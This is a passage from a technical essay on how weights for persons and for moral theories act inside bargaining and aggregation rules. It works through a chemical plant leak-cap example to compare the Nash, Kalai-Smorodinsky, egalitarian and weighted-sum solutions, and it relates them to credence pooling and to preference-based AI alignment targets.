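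A weighted sum can always be written without weights, but doing so only changes the units. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so one can multiply Ann's utilities by w and Bob's by v before adding them. In the risk-cap example, adding the two groups' utilities as they stand gives a best cap of 0.25. Doubling the residents' scale lowers it to about 0.06, though both sums are "unweighted". Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on other points but accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted utilitarianism.

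The argument for equal weights needs two more assumptions. The first is that well-being is comparable between people, so that it makes sense to say a banana does as much for Ann as for Bob. The second, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality, is that an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people merely trade places in how well off they are. If bananas and coconuts give Ann and Bob the same levels of well-being, w must equal v, so both are one half. This is a good argument for equal weights, but it depends on the Principle of Impartiality, which anyone who thinks that some people should count for more will reject.

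Harsanyi's other argument uses a veil of ignorance. An observer chooses between prospects while having an equal chance of being any of the people affected, and would take on that person's tastes as well as their place. If the observer maximises expected utility, each person's utility gets a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of people. The philosopher John Rawls accepted a similar veil but thought that people behind it would choose whatever is best for the worst-off person, a rule that cannot be expressed as a sum with fixed weights.

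Even if Harsanyi is right, people get equal weight because the observer has an equal chance of being each of them. An observer with a 70% chance of being Ann would give Ann a weight of 0.7. These weights are probabilities, like credences, but evidence must not change them. Real officials usually know whether they live near the plant, and the veil is useful only if they set this knowledge aside. The equal chances come from a prior commitment to impartiality, so the veil illustrates the case for equal weight more than it proves it.

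### Preferences as a target for AI

Some AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this target in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. One of their objections is that the theorem most naturally covers preferences about one's own welfare, while developers often collect preferences of other kinds. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories. Counting their answers equally may measure enjoyment fairly, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should reproduce the stories. Similarly, if most of the people who label harmful content overlook certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their equally weighted labels will overlook those kinds too.

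They suggest other rules for such cases, including a veto for copyright holders and choosing labellers from the people most exposed to the harm. They also doubt that utilities are generally comparable between people. They consider a single system that optimises everyone's preferences both computationally intractable and politically unrealistic, and instead propose many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that its stakeholders have negotiated.

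A leak cap is the kind of norm Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind. Their criticism therefore counts against giving the plant's controller a sum of preferences to maximise, but it doesn't settle how residents and customers should negotiate the cap. They mention that an agreement may be fair if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position and the bargain meets certain symmetry constraints. In bargaining theory, the usual symmetry condition is that parties in identical positions get identical outcomes, which rules out unequal weights. Equal weight would then be a condition on the negotiation.

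### Theories and people compared

Credences and equal weights for persons look alike on paper, but they behave differently when circumstances change.

Finding a contradiction in the risk theory should reduce its credence to zero, but refuting the residents' moral views should not reduce their weight at all. Evidence can affect people's influence in other ways. A wind survey might show that no leak could reach a certain street, so the people there were never at risk. If residents overestimate how toxic the chemical is, the official could use the utilities they would have if they knew the facts. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whose view Greaves reports, hold that people are sovereign over their tastes but that others need not defer to their beliefs about facts. On that view, better information can change a person's utilities or show that the decision does not affect them, but showing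 that an affected person holds a false moral theory does neither.

Theories also differ from persons in that a theory has no complaint when it loses. A resident who loses after getting less weight than other people can complain that the procedure counted them for more, even if the cap turns out to be the best one. Equal weight removes that complaint, but not every complaint a resident could have. Bengtson and Nielsen describe a voter, Little, who is the only member of a permanent minority and always loses. They suspect that Little might not have enough influence even with two votes.

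Splitting a theory into identical copies leaves the outcome of the weighted Nash solution unchanged, as it should. But people are not copies of one another, however much they agree. Suppose the cap affects ten people, seven of them residents, and each has an exponent of 1/10, which puts the cap at about 0.18. If an eighth resident with the same preferences moves in, everyone's exponent becomes 1/11 and the cap falls to about 0.16. It should fall, because a leak could now harm one more person. For the same reason, two neighbours who come to agree should each keep their own weight. Clone independence is still the right requirement for organisations. If a residents' association splits in two and each member's weight goes with them, the cap should not change.

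These differences come from what the numbers represent. At most one of two incompatible theories is true, so a fully informed official would give one theory a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and would no longer need a compromise between them. The same official would still need a compromise between ten people, because they would still have ten sets of interests.

Persons' weights can therefore be added like credences. They can sum to 1, and a group's weight can be the total of its members' weights. But the rules for revising credences do not apply to them. Equality is also a natural starting point for persons, and anyone who departs from it owes the others a reason, whereas there is no reason to start with equal credences in whatever theories happen to be on a list. This applies to people as bearers of interests. If the official consults residents as witnesses, for instance about how often the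 alarm has failed, the weight of their testimony should depend on its reliability, much as a credence does.

### Equal in what respect?

"Equal weight" could still mean several things. The table gives the cap that each of four kinds of equality produces in the risk-cap example, first between the two groups and then among ten people, seven residents and three customers. Each person has their group's utility.

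| What is equal | Cap with two groups | Cap with ten people |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, under majority rule | Tie | 0 |
| Exponents, in the Nash solution | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Multipliers, in a weighted sum | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gains over disagreement | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Equal votes let the seven residents get everything they want. Equal exponents among persons favour the residents but still give the customers some of what they want. Equal multipliers and equal gains make sense only if half a unit of utility means as much to a resident as to a customer. Equal gains also take no account of how many people are in each group. The cap would stay at 0.38 if there were seventy residents, because each resident's gain would still have to match each customer's.

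Immorlica and colleagues propose equality of power, under which each person's influence on the outcome is allowed to lower the total utility of the others by the same amount. Without monetary payments, there is no natural scale for adding those utilities, so they choose one on which everyone would gain equally from a little more power. They assume that each person has a preferred outcome and that the person's loss grows with the square of the distance from it. They prove that, in this model, a large enough population always has an outcome that comes as close as one likes to satisfying these conditions while also maximising the rescaled total utility.

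For a single issue, the outcome is the median of people's preferred positions. Suppose five people, too few for the theorem but enough to illustrate the idea, prefer caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Equal multipliers, with everyone's losses on the same scale, would give the average, 0.42. Equal power gives the median, 0.3, and the cap would stay there even if the last person asked for 1. The chosen scale shrinks the utilities of people who are far from the outcome or feel strongly about it, so equal power usually requires unequal multipliers.

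When there are several issues, people can put more of their power into the ones they care about, and shifting an outcome takes more power where the rest of the population cares more. This could work for a specification with a leak cap, a noise limit and a rule on reporting accidents, since residents might compromise on the reporting rule to get a lower cap. If the cap is the only issue, equal power doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels.

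The arguments from worth and disagreement support a rule that treats people alike, so that swapping two people's names would not change the result. Equal votes, equal exponents and equal power all meet this condition, as do equal multipliers if utilities are comparable. The relational argument favours equal votes or exponents more directly, because votes and exponents are both forms of arbitrary power. None of the arguments requires equal gains. With equal exponents for the two groups, residents gain 0.67 and customers 0.58; with equal exponents for the ten people, each resident gains 0.82 and each customer 0.42.

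## What a weight does inside a bargaining solution

The same weights can have a moderate effect under one rule and an extreme effect under another. Suppose the developer in the risk-cap example gives residents a weight of 1 and customers a weight of 3. The leak cap is then 0.6 under the weighted Nash solution, 0.72 under the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and 1, the loosest legal cap, under a weighted sum of utilities.

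### Four rules

Let a be the residents' weight and b the customers'. An option gives residents utility u₁ and customers utility u₂. If the two groups fail to agree, they get d₁ and d₂. The most utility each group could get from an option both would accept is m₁ for residents and m₂ for customers. An option is efficient if no other option is better for one group without being worse for the other.

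| Rule | What it picks |
|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | The option with the largest (u₁ − d₁)^a × (u₂ − d₂)^b |
| Weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky | The efficient option where (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) and (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) are in the ratio a to b |
| Weighted egalitarian | The efficient option where u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ are in the ratio a to b |
| Weighted sum | The option with the largest a·u₁ + b·u₂ |

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the equal-weight forms of all four rules, along with the weighted Nash rule. *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution* (García Segarra and Ginés Vilar) attributes the weighted Kalai-Smorodinsky formula to the economist William Thomson. The weighted egalitarian rule is also called the proportional solution, which *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*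 (Driesen, 2016) defines for any number of parties.

Only the ratio of the weights matters in these formulas, so weights of 1 and 3 are equivalent to 0.25 and 0.75, but the formulas use the ratio differently. If residents have weight 1 and customers have weight 3, the weighted sum accepts any change that gives customers one more unit of utility and takes less than three from residents. The Nash rule compares percentage changes, so it accepts a small change that raises the customers' gain by 1% if it lowers the residents' gain by less than 3%. The other two rules use the weights to set how the groups' final gains compare, regardless of how much one group must lose for the other to gain a unit.

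### When the frontier is straight

The frontier is the set of efficient pairs of utilities. If the customers' utility were x instead of √x, every unit of utility that residents lost would go to customers, and the frontier would be a straight line. The Nash product would be (1 − x)^a × x^b, which is largest at x = b/(a + b). With a weight of 1 for residents and 3 for customers, residents would get 0.25 and customers 0.75, so each group's share would equal its fraction of the total weight. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would give the same division with the same weights.

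This match between weight and share depends on disagreement being worth 0 to both sides. Gerchak (2015), in *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, derives the general formula. When two parties divide an amount K and the first has weight α, the first party gets

α(K − d₁ − d₂) + d₁

Each party first gets what it would have had without a deal, and the weights determine only how the rest is divided. If residents valued manual control at 0.3, equal weights would give them 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 of the total.

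By contrast, a weighted sum on the same line equals a(1 − x) + bx, which rises with x if b is larger than a and falls if b is smaller. Weights of 0.51 for residents and 0.49 for customers therefore put the cap at 0, and swapping the weights puts it at 1. With equal weights, every cap has the same total. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes this tie for two people dividing a dollar, where even giving one person the whole dollar is optimal. Using 0.51 as a multiplier on a straight frontier is therefore unsuitable for someone who wants it to mean slightly more than half.

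### The risk-cap example solved

Customers in the actual example have utility √x, so the frontier curves. To find the Nash cap, take the logarithm of (1 − x)^a × (√x)^b, which is a·ln(1 − x) + (b/2)·ln x. This is largest where its slope is zero, so a/(1 − x) = b/(2x), and therefore

x = b/(2a + b)

The Kalai-Smorodinsky cap solves (1 − x)/√x = a/b. For the weighted sum, setting the slope to zero gives x = (b/2a)², so the cap reaches 1 when customers have twice the residents' weight and stays there if customers' relative weight increases further.

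| Weights, residents to customers | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.092 | 0.028 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.382 | 0.250 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.500 | 0.610 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.600 | 0.718 | 1 |

On the illustrative scale from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year, changing the weights from equal to 1 and 3 moves the Nash cap from about 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 1,700. The same change moves the weighted-sum cap from about 1 in 3,900 to 1 in 1,000, the top of the scale.

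The Nash rule reacts less because it counts a unit of utility for more when a group has gained little. Near its chosen cap, a unit counts for the group's weight divided by the group's gain. With exponents of 1 for residents and 3 for customers, residents gain 0.4 and customers about 0.77, so a unit counts for 1/0.4 = 2.5 for residents and 3/0.77 = 3.9 for customers. A weighted sum with multipliers of 2.5 and 3.9 would choose the same cap, so exponents in the ratio 3 to 1 have the same effect here as multipliers in a ratio of only about 1.55 to 1.

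Equal exponents do not put the cap at the midpoint, because the square root halves the customers' exponent ((√x)^b = x^(b/2)). Customers with diminishing returns therefore bargain as if they had half their official weight. Kıbrıs uses the same two curves to model a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and gets the same equal-weight answers of 1/3 and 0.38. He then lets both sides choose their declared utilities. The candidate does better by declaring utility proportional to the tariff, whatever the other side declares, and this raises the Nash tariff from 1/3 to 1/2.

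Customers could do the same with the leak cap. Reporting x instead of √x would move the Nash cap to 0.5, the same result as doubling their weight. So a developer who sets the weights carefully but accepts the utilities as reported still leaves another way to gain the same influence. Outside evidence on what a looser cap saves would help check the customers' report.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules coincide here because each group's largest possible gain is 1, so equalizing the fractions of those largest gains is the same as equalizing the gains themselves. The rules give different results when the largest gains differ. If residents valued manual control at 0.3, the largest gain would be 0.7 for residents and about 0.84 for customers. With equal weights, the cap would then be 0.267 under Kalai-Smorodinsky, 0.225 under the egalitarian rule and 0.233 under Nash. The cap under the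 weighted sum would stay at 0.25 because that rule does not depend on the disagreement point.

Even with equal weights, the two solutions differ on what is fair. The Nash cap gives residents 0.67 and customers 0.58, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky cap gives both 0.62. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general tendency for the Nash solution to react more strongly to an advantage on one side. Kalai-Smorodinsky instead rests on the idea that two players who could each hope for 1 deserve equal shares, and the paper cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to this solution. In the risk-cap example, however, Kalai-Smorodinsky reacts more strongly to weights, since tripling the customers' weight moves its cap by 0.34 and the Nash cap by 0.27.

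### The axioms that separate the rules

Economists usually defend a bargaining rule by listing properties, called axioms, that a good rule should have, and then proving that only one rule has them all. Nash used four in 1950:

1. Efficiency: the rule picks an efficient option.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the parties would leave the possible utilities and the disagreement point unchanged, both parties get the same utility.
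3. Scale invariance: measuring a party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the chosen option.
4. Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice stays the same. Many economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Of the four rules, only Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky are scale invariant. If an analyst changes units so that all the residents' utilities double, the caps under these two rules do not move. With equal weights, the weighted sum tightens the cap from 0.25 to 0.06, as before, which helps residents. The egalitarian rule hurts them by loosening the cap from 0.38 to 0.61, because they now seem to be doing twice as well and need less to keep level with customers.

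Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence. If a regulator lowers the legal maximum to x = 0.5 and disagreement is still worth 0 to both groups, the equal-weight Nash cap stays at 0.333. The Kalai-Smorodinsky cap falls from 0.382 to 0.268, because the most customers could hope for has dropped from 1 to 0.71. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether hopes that nobody could fully satisfy should affect a compromise. Driesen, following the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, treats such hopes as part of the psychology of negotiation. They seem less relevant to a developer who wants a justified cap and does not need to predict what real negotiators would accept.

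Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other parties' largest possible gains stay the same. The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose two parties can have the utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery over these, and disagreement gives them nothing. With equal weights, the Nash rule picks (0.75, 0.75). An engineer then finds an option worth (1, 0.7). The Nash rule switches to it, so the second party loses 0.05 because the technology improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead raises both parties to about 0.77, using a lottery that includes the new option. Individual monotonicity is therefore an advantage for a specification that people will revise as safety engineering improves.

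| Rule | Scale invariance | Contraction independence | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum | No | Yes | No |

Unequal weights violate Nash's symmetry axiom. The straight frontier is a symmetric problem when disagreement is worth 0 to both groups, but weights of 1 and 3 give one group three times as much as the other. As Kıbrıs explains, the weighted Nash rules are the rules that satisfy the rest of Nash's axioms. Dubra (2003), in *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proves a similar result for two parties, using efficiency, scale invariance, individual monotonicity and a restricted form of contraction independence.

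The remaining axioms hold for every set of weights, so they don't help in choosing one. Economists often call the weights bargaining power, which makes sense for predicting what negotiators will agree on. A developer deciding what cap to set needs a reason for the weights from outside bargaining theory.

Unequal weights can also make Kalai-Smorodinsky leave gains unused where equal weights would not. Suppose the groups do not conflict on one clause of the specification, so both could have their maximum of 1. If customers have a weight of 3 and residents a weight of 1, gains in proportion to the weights give customers 1 and residents only a third, although residents could have the rest without customers losing anything. Dubra's version of the rule lets a party with room to gain keep gaining, so both get 1. García Segarra and Ginés Vilar object that this makes the rule discontinuous, meaning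 that a tiny change in the options can make the outcome jump.

They propose weighting the losses instead. Each party gives up some fraction of its largest possible gain, and a party with three times the weight gives up a third as large a fraction. If both parties can get their maximum at once, the rule gives it to them. With equal weights, the rule is the ordinary Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but weights of 1 and 3 put the leak cap at 0.626 instead of 0.718. A developer who chooses Kalai-Smorodinsky must therefore still decide whether the weights apply to gains or to losses.

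### Nash weights as a guarantee

Each party's Nash exponent, or weight, can be interpreted as its probability of dictating the outcome in a lottery, whether or not the frontier is straight. For two parties, Anbarci and Sun (2012) prove in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* that the weighted Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies contraction independence and always gives each party at least its expected payoff from this lottery.

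With weights of 1 and 3, the lottery sets the cap at 0 with probability 0.25 and at 1 with probability 0.75, which gives residents an expected utility of 0.25 and customers 0.75. The Nash cap of 0.6 gives them 0.4 and 0.77, so both do better. The weighted sum sets the cap at 1 and gives residents a utility of 0, which breaks the guarantee.

In the example, the proof first adds options so that every pair of utilities up to the straight line touching the frontier at the Nash point, (0.4, 0.77), is available. Residents could then get at most 1.6 and customers at most 1.03. The lottery would give residents 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 and customers 0.75 × 1.03 = 0.77, which is the Nash point. No available pair is better for one group without being worse for the other, so a rule that satisfies the guarantee must choose this point. By contraction independence, the choice stays the same when the added options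 are removed.

This result lets us interpret a party's Nash weight as its chance of dictating the outcome, which the party can treat as its minimum entitlement. But the weights are still an input. Anbarci and Sun show which rule goes with a lottery with chances of 0.25 and 0.75, and leave open why anyone should use that lottery instead of an equal one.

### Weights that enter twice

A lottery over dictators can also serve as the disagreement point, as it can for moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt already use credences as exponents, so in their approach each credence would then count twice, once as an exponent and once as a probability in the lottery.

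The same thing can happen with residents and customers. If the weights sum to 1, the lottery is worth a to residents and b to customers, and the Nash rule maximises

(1 − x − a)^a × (√x − b)^b

With equal weights, the cap is 0.369, compared with 0.333 when disagreement is worth 0 to both groups. With weights of 1 and 3, the cap is 0.701, compared with 0.600.

| Disagreement point | Equal exponents | Exponents of 1 and 3 |
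|---|---|---|
| Both groups get 0 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Lottery with chances of 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.655 | 0.701 |

In this case, the lottery alone moves the cap further than the exponents alone. Residents will not accept less than 0.25, so they refuse any cap above 0.75. Customers will not accept less than 0.75, so they refuse any cap below about 0.56. The exponents only determine where the cap falls within that narrow range. On a straight frontier, they would have no effect, because no deal could improve on the lottery for both groups.

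There is little reason to count the weights twice when the parties are people. Moral theories need an invented disagreement point, but residents and customers have a real one, because manual control would continue if they failed to agree. Anbarci and Sun's result shows that the exponents already protect each group's proportional claim when disagreement is worth nothing, so the lottery isn't needed for that purpose in that case. A developer who uses the lottery anyway should publish the cap with and without it, because the lottery can change the cap as much as a substantial change in the weights would.

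### When weights change nothing

In bargaining theory, every party has a veto because, as Kıbrıs points out, an agreement needs everyone's consent. If residents valued manual control at 0.3, they would refuse any cap above 0.7, however small their weight. Under the Nash rule, weights of 1 and 3 would give a cap of 0.42, and weights of 1 and 99 would give 0.686. Even with a weight of zero, residents would still get a value of 0.3, because the rule excludes any option that someone would refuse. The weighted sum lacks this protection unless it is added. With weights of 1 and 3, it would give a cap of 1, which residents like less than having no deal.

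A hard constraint can also make weights irrelevant. Suppose the law forbids caps above 0.4, and disagreement is again worth 0 to both groups. The Nash rule then gives 0.4 whenever the customers' weight is at least four thirds of the residents', so ratios of 2 and 20 lead to the same specification.

An analyst can treat such a limit as a constraint or as a disagreement point, and the choice can change the result. Suppose residents say they will accept no cap above 0.4, which means they insist on a utility of at least 0.6. If this is a constraint on the options, weights of 1 and 3 give a Nash cap of 0.4. If 0.6 is instead the residents' disagreement utility, the rule counts only what they get beyond 0.6, and the cap falls to 0.24. The residents' demand is the same in both cases, but only the second treatment assumes that they would get 0.6 if talks failed, so an analyst needs evidence of that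 before using it.

Choo and colleagues use no weights. In their model of approval processes, a stakeholder accepts a lottery over the options if its expected utility meets that stakeholder's private threshold. In one example with three stakeholders and three options, no single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%.

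Their basic algorithm proposes a lottery and asks the stakeholders whether they accept it. When one of them refuses, the algorithm works out which lotteries that stakeholder would accept. It does this by testing mixtures of an option the stakeholder accepts and one the stakeholder rejects, narrowing down the point where the answer changes. It then looks for a lottery that satisfies every limit it has learned so far, and asks again. The main result is that this always ends with either a lottery that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. For n stakeholders, m options and numbers measured to a precision of ε, the number of questions is at most of the order of

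n² + n·m·log(1/ε)

The first term arises because the algorithm may need to consult all n stakeholders again after each of up to n refusals. The second comes from learning each stakeholder's limits in detail. When stakeholders vastly outnumber options, a randomised version needs to learn the limits of only a small fraction of stakeholders, on average. Choo and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

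A stakeholder who speaks for one person has the same veto in this model as one who speaks for a million. The thresholds determine much of what weights would otherwise determine. If residents insist on a utility of 0.64 and customers on 0.6, the only acceptable cap is 0.36, and no choice of weights could change it. Stakeholders who set their own thresholds therefore choose how much influence to claim, and if they all claim a lot, no option will be acceptable to everyone.

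When no lottery is acceptable to every stakeholder, weights matter again. An obvious fallback is to choose the lottery that the most stakeholders accept, which gives each stakeholder a weight of one. Choo and colleagues show that finding this lottery is NP-hard even when everyone's utilities and thresholds are known, so no efficient method is likely to work for every large case.

### Is a bargaining solution rational?

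Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is consistent with rationality. Rationality here means that an arbitrator ranks all options and all lotteries over them in a way that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. A solution is consistent with such a ranking if it always picks exactly the options and lotteries that the arbitrator ranks highest. The result is about this imagined arbitrator, and the parties themselves may still be rational.

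The proof uses one object that two people both want. Giving it to the first person yields utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to the second yields (0, 1). Both solutions instead pick (0.5, 0.5), which a fair coin toss achieves, so the arbitrator must rank the toss strictly above each gift. An expected-utility maximiser cannot do this, because it values the toss at the average of its values for the two gifts, and an average cannot be higher than both.

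Peitler and Schlag state the result for equal weights and say that the underlying point is well known. The same reasoning covers unequal weights, because a weighted average of two values cannot exceed both of them. With weights of 1 and 3, for example, the Nash rule would pick a lottery with chances of 0.25 and 0.75.

Peitler argues that people favour the coin toss for reasons unrelated to the value of randomising in itself. They may enjoy equal treatment in public, need a way to break a tie, or want to stop a biased arbitrator from rewarding a favourite. He thinks the toss loses its special appeal if an unbiased arbitrator makes it in secret. But the worry about bias matters for safety specifications, because affected people have no guarantee that a developer is unbiased. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the Nash approach violates one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but they do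 not count this as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate at least one.

The conflict does not arise in the risk-cap example, where the frontier curves. A rational arbitrator who used multipliers of 2.5 for residents and 3.9 for customers would choose the same cap as the Nash rule with exponents of 1 and 3. But if the frontier had a different shape, matching the Nash rule would generally require different multipliers. On a straight frontier, no multipliers would make a compromise the arbitrator's only best choice.

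Peitler prefers relative utilitarianism, which rescales each party's utility so that disagreement scores 0 and its best acceptable outcome scores 1, then adds the scores. His weighted version multiplies each score by the party's weight before adding. It meets the rationality condition, and unlike an ordinary weighted sum, its result doesn't depend on the units used for each party's utility. But both groups' utilities in the risk-cap example already run from 0 to 1, so the rule gives the same caps as the weighted sum, 0.25 for equal weights and 1 for weights of 1 and 3. With a cap of 1, the residents, who have a quarter of the weight, gain nothing over disagreement.

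## Combining each person's credences with equal weight for persons

Residents and customers can be as unsure about morality as the safety official is. If a developer asks each of them how plausible they find the risk theory and the production theory, the answers give one set of credences per person. The developer can then both weight the theories by each person's credences and count every person equally.

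### How the exponents average

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo must decide what share x of a plant's improvement fund to spend on preventing leaks. The rest will go toward raising output. The risk theory scores a division at x and the production theory scores it at 1 − x. Ada and Ben each have credence 0.9 in the risk theory, while Cleo is certain of the production theory.

Let each person rank the divisions by a credence-weighted Nash product. For Ada and for Ben, the value of a division is x^0.9 × (1 − x)^0.1. For Cleo, it is 1 − x. Society then takes a second Nash product, this time over persons, with an exponent of 1/3 for each. The risk theory's exponents come to 0.9/3 + 0.9/3 + 0 = 0.6, so society maximises

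x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4

which is largest at x = 0.6. The same steps work for any number of people and theories. If uⱼ is theory j's score, pᵢⱼ is person i's credence in theory j, and p̄ⱼ is the mean of those credences over n people, then

∏ᵢ (∏ⱼ uⱼ^pᵢⱼ)^(1/n) = ∏ⱼ uⱼ^p̄ⱼ

The right-hand side is the Nash product for a single moral parliament whose seats are allocated in proportion to the population's mean credences. This is because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, maximising a credence-weighted Nash product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Averaging those averages across people, with equal weight for each person, gives an average of the logarithms weighted by the population's mean credences.

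The derivation works only if everyone uses the same choiceworthiness function for each theory and disagreement is worth zero to every theory and every person. Each person's exponents must also add up to the same total. Credences meet this condition because they sum to 1. Without it, squaring Ada's values would leave her own ranking of the divisions unchanged but double her weight in society's product and move the share to 0.675.

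If Ada, Ben and Cleo were replaced with three people who each have credence 0.6 in the risk theory, the rule would again give 0.6, even though these three agree completely. The result is the same with a sharp moral conflict as with none because only the mean enters the final formula. Each person affects the mean equally, but the rule does not protect each person's gain separately. At x = 0.6, Ada and Ben each get about 80% of the highest value they could have had, and Cleo gets 40%. A Kalai-Smorodinsky rule between persons would equalise those percentages, setting the share at 0.41 for Ada, Ben and Cleo and leaving it at 0.6 for the three who agree.

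How credences are divided among people also matters if the fallback's value is not zero. Suppose the fallback scores 0.2 on both theories, and society subtracts the value each person places on it before multiplying. The share is then 0.57 for Ada, Ben and Cleo, but still 0.6 for the three who agree.

Some work in AI does not model separate persons. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) takes the standard formal model for combining individuals' welfare and replaces the individuals with theories, weighted by credence. This suits one uncertain agent but skips a step for several people, because conflict within a person and conflict across persons are different problems, as Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Resolving conflict across persons requires defining an external rule that makes trade-offs fairly, whereas resolving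 it within a person requires learning how that person wants the trade-off made.

Ada might not want a Nash product to settle her doubts, and she might have no firm answer. Flanigan and Si model people who hold several authoritative priorities, and keep a separate tally of the reasons for each option. If both tallies are low, the person is indifferent, as when a trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when it must hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers. A method that forces a choice records a preference in both cases. In their simulations, letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

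### Other ways to combine the two weights

The averaging result depends on using the Nash product at both levels. If people rank divisions by expected choiceworthiness instead, Ada and Ben each score a division at 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. Their worst outcome is x = 0, so each gains 0.8x over it. Cleo's worst outcome is x = 1, and she gains 1 − x over it. The Nash product over persons is then proportional to x² × (1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3. Adding the three scores with equal weight gives 1.2 + 0.6x, which is largest when the whole fund goes to preventing leaks.

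| Credences in the risk theory | Nash over theories, then persons | Expected choiceworthiness, then Nash | Expected choiceworthiness, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51, 0.51, 0 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0 |

The middle rule keeps persons separate, but it discards most of the information about their doubts. Someone with credence 0.51 in the risk theory gains 0.02x over their worst outcome, and the Nash rule ignores the factor of 0.02, so a person who barely leans towards the theory counts as much as one who is certain of it. The sum uses the strength of each credence, but it goes to an extreme whenever the mean credence is not exactly a half.

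Like the double Nash rule, the sum depends only on mean credences. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) explain in *Opinion Pooling* that when everyone shares one utility function, an option's expected utility under the averaged credences equals the average of people's expected utilities. Averaging therefore never overturns a unanimous preference. They also report Mongin's theorem that no other way of merging credences into a single set guarantees this.

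This fails when people value the outcomes differently. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Jasper and Kamal are deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist movie. Jasper values a documentary at 3 and a heist movie at −5, and he is 75% sure the film is a documentary. Kamal values a heist movie at 3 and a documentary at −5, and he is 75% sure it is a heist movie. Each expects the film to be worth 1, compared with 0 for staying at home. Their average credence in each genre is 50%, which makes the film's expected value −1 by either man's values, so the group stays at home although both wanted to go.

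Perhaps the group is right. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) argues that agreement is less compelling when it rests on incompatible beliefs, because at least one party may be mistaken, whereas tastes cannot be wrong. For agreement to count, the paper would also require that some single belief could justify everyone's preference. Jasper's preference requires being more than 62.5% sure of the documentary and Kamal's requires being less than 37.5% sure, so no single belief could justify both.

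The same thing can happen with moral theories if Ada and Cleo both speak of "the risk theory" but disagree about what it implies. Multiplying each person's own values would still respect any preference they all shared, but it would no longer reduce to one parliament with mean credences, because there would be no common list of theories to seat. A developer who wants to use the averaging result should therefore settle what each theory implies about the options before asking people how plausible they find it.

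How precisely the developer must measure the credences depends on the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories. With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash rule picks the middle option for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. If the fund had a compromise that good, Cleo's credence could rise from 0 to 0.3 without changing the decision. On the straight trade-off between x and 1 − x, the same change would move the share from 0.6 to 0.7.

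### What a mean credence of 0.6 means

AI researchers have used population figures and degrees of belief interchangeably. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) let a theory's credence come from either the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. They also describe it as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours the theory. Szabo and Modgil give two theories credences of 0.5 each when a population divides evenly between them. But if half of that population is certain of one theory and half is certain of the other, nobody has a credence of 0.5, just as nobody among Ada, Ben and Cleo has a credence of 0.6.

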